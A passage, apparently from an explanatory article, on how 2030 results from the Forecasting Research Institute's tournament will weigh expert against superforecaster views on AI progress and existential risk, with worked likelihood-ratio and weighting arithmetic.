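Many of the tournament's remaining questions, and most of the collaboration's, have deadlines in 2030. The results will show which groups forecast the medium term better, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. No such link appeared in the first 38 results, but those covered only about three years. Some of the new questions also bear more directly on the dispute, asking how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work and how much of the American economy software will account for. The answers will be better evidence of how fast AI changes society than another test score.

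One outcome of a forecasting question can be much stronger evidence than the other. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09. That would be weak evidence against the experts, and it would take many such results to provide strong evidence.

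If humanity survives until 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.0002, because both groups confidently predicted survival. Nearly all the pessimists who took part expected it too, so it will be very weak evidence against them.

The hardest question, which the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open, is how far a good record on 2030 should increase trust in someone's forecast for 2100. Suppose the results make you 80% confident that the concerned group understood AI progress better than the skeptics, and that you previously gave the two groups equal weight. If skill at predicting progress carried over completely to predicting catastrophe, your weight on the concerned group would rise to 80%, and your linear pool of 20% and 0.12% would go from about 10% to 16%. If you think there is only a 30% chance that the skill carries over, the new weight is:

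0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

Your estimate then rises only to about 12%. By the same reasoning, a clear win for the skeptics would lower it to about 8%. Nobody knows whether 30% is the right figure, and readers who want to learn from the results should choose their own before they see who won.
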